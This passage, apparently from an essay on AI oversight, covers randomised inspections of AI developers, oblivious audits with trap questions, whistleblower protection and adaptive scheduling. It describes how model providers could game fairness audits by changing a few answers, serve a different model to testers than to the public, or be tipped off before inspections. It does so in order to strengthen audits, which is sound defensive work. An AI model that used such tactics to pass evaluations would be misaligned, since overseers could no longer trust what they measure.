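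In a simpler method, the auditor publishes the hash of a secret number, combines the number with the public value to make the draw, and reveals the number afterwards. But revealing the number exposes every draw that depends on it, so the auditor would need a new one each month. With a verifiable random function, the auditor can use one key for years, because proofs of past draws do not help anyone predict later ones.

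### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof shows only which inspections were due, so outsiders also need an inspection record to check that they took place. The developer knows whether anyone came, but it may not complain about a missed inspection if it benefits from a lax auditor.

The auditor must also face a penalty when a skipped inspection is exposed. Because the proof is certain to expose it, the penalty only has to exceed what the auditor saves by skipping, which is 1 unit in the inspection game. A law could impose the penalty, but damage to the auditor's reputation might be enough. Suppose the auditor has promised to inspect with probability 0.21, and the developer stops believing the promise once a skipped inspection is exposed. The auditor saves 1 unit once by skipping, then loses 1.04 on every later report because its expected payoff falls from −0.21 to −1.25. If it gives each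 future report at least half the weight of the one before, it does better to keep its promise. Without proofs, skipped random inspections go unnoticed, so the auditor no longer has this incentive.

The proof does not show that the auditor inspected thoroughly. As an earlier example showed, a duty to make visits barely reduces misreporting if the auditor can choose how carefully to look. Backchecks are the obvious remedy, and a separate body could select them using its own secret key. If the auditor inspected 21 of 100 reports and that body repeated a fifth of the inspections, it would repeat about four, and the auditor would not know which ones until it had finished its work.

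An overseer also cannot detect a leak from the proofs, because an auditor that warned a friendly developer before every visit would still produce valid ones. The overseer would have to look for indirect signs, such as a developer often changing its settings the day before an inspection.

### Hiding which questions count

An auditor can hide which of its questions matter, even from a developer that knows an audit is under way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this with AI systems that make yes-or-no decisions. It cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements, and had deleted the advertisements those searches would bring up.

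The audit in their paper measures unfairness by comparing how often a system decides in favour of people in two groups. A provider that knows the questions can cheat by changing very few answers. It has to change only two to hide one percentage point of the gap in an audit of 400 people, half from each group. The auditor can try to detect this by including questions whose true answers it already has, perhaps because it previously put them to the public service as an ordinary user. The auditor will notice if the provider changes one of those answers. But if it has true answers to only 20 of the 400 questions and the provider changes two answers, the chance that it notices is just under 10%.

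Godinot and colleagues therefore have the provider answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor reads the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides its choice from the provider. They prove that a provider must then falsify many more answers to hide the same unfairness.

The provider needs a safety margin because the gap among the auditor's hidden questions will differ by chance from the gap in the full set. Suppose the auditor hides its 400 questions at random among 4,000, the system decides in people's favour about half the time, the permitted gap is 10 percentage points and the true gap is 11. To be about 95% sure of passing, the provider has to reduce the gap in the full set to roughly 2 points by changing about 176 answers. With the 20 trap questions, the auditor would then catch the provider about 59% of the time. If the provider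 could recognise half of the trap questions, that chance would drop to about 36%, so the auditor's earlier requests have to look like ordinary use.

Trap questions would also help with the problem in the Llama 4 dispute, where the tested model differed from the one offered to the public. An auditor can collect answers from the public service over several weeks, then repeat the questions in a formal test to see whether both sets of answers come from the same system. This is easier with yes-or-no decisions than with a chatbot, which may word its answer differently each time, so the auditor would need to compare many answers before concluding that the systems differ.

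### Random selection and whistleblowers

Random inspection can deter a company and also protect the people who report it. If only three people knew about a problem and an audit follows a week after one of them reports it in confidence, the company can guess who talked. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that if some audits are random, the company cannot be sure that anyone reported it.

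The number δ measures this protection. One report may change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ, so watching the audits adds at most δ/2 to a company's chance of correctly guessing whether somebody filed that report. If δ is 0.1 and the company would otherwise be right half the time, it can be right at most 55% of the time. Filing more reports weakens the protection, and after three reports the limit is 65%.

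Richter and Kusner prove that auditing an organisation at random most of the time, and otherwise auditing the one with the most reports, is barely better than ignoring the reports. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time, so it picks the most-reported organisation at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by pure chance. They instead propose adding random noise to a running count of the reports and auditing the organisation with the highest noisy count. This did substantially better in their simulations.

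The improvement depends on one organisation attracting clearly more reports than the rest. A serious problem at an AI developer might reach the auditor through a single employee, but under the guarantee, with δ at 0.1, a single report can raise the developer's chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. An auditor that receives a credible warning of immediate danger would presumably investigate anyway, and it should tell potential whistleblowers this before they come forward.

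Publishing the proofs of a random draw could undo the protection it gives informants. If the auditor inspects when the published number was above the 0.2 threshold for inspection, the developer can tell that something else prompted the visit and may start looking for an informant. The auditor could instead show its proofs to a court or a parliamentary committee, which would publicly confirm only that the auditor had carried out every inspection the draw required. The developer would then have to trust that body, which is a weaker assurance than checking the proofs itself.

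### How much to leave to chance

A strictly random draw ignores everything the auditor knows about the developers. In the simulations based on Gujarat's regulator, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage in using past results, in simulated audits of stored data where a program learned when to check and how much to sample. The program used about 83% fewer resources than sampling a tenth of the data at every step. It missed the damage in 7.5% of the audits where there was any, compared with 50% for the fixed sampling.

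The second comparison overstates the program's advantage. Lin and colleagues explain that frequent audits often take place while there is still little damage to find, and the program did better partly by waiting for the damage to grow. They did not test a random schedule, and the simulated cheats did not adapt to being watched, so the results provide little evidence about deterrence.

Targeting also gives the auditor back the discretion that a binding draw removes. If an auditor doesn't inspect a developer for a year, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor had no suspicions or just wanted to avoid a difficult inspection. To address this, the auditor could guarantee every report a minimum chance of inspection and use its remaining staff time to inspect reports it finds suspicious. With 100 reports and enough staff for 30 inspections, drawing each report with probability 0.21 would use about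 21 inspections, enough to deter the developer in the inspection game, and leave about nine for suspicious reports. With staff for only 15, the auditor could not guarantee every report that minimum, and would do better to apply it to the most important ones.

The auditor could also use its suspicions to give each report its own probability of inspection before the public value appears. For example, it could assign 0.5 to 20 suspicious reports and 0.21 to the other 80, for an average of about 27 inspections. It would deposit a hash of the list with an outside body so that it could not lower a probability after seeing which reports the draw had selected. When the auditor later revealed the list, the outside body could check both the draw and whether the auditor's suspicions had been accurate. An auditor that wanted to spare a developer could still pretend to have no suspicions about it, but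 it could not give any of that developer's reports a probability below 0.21.
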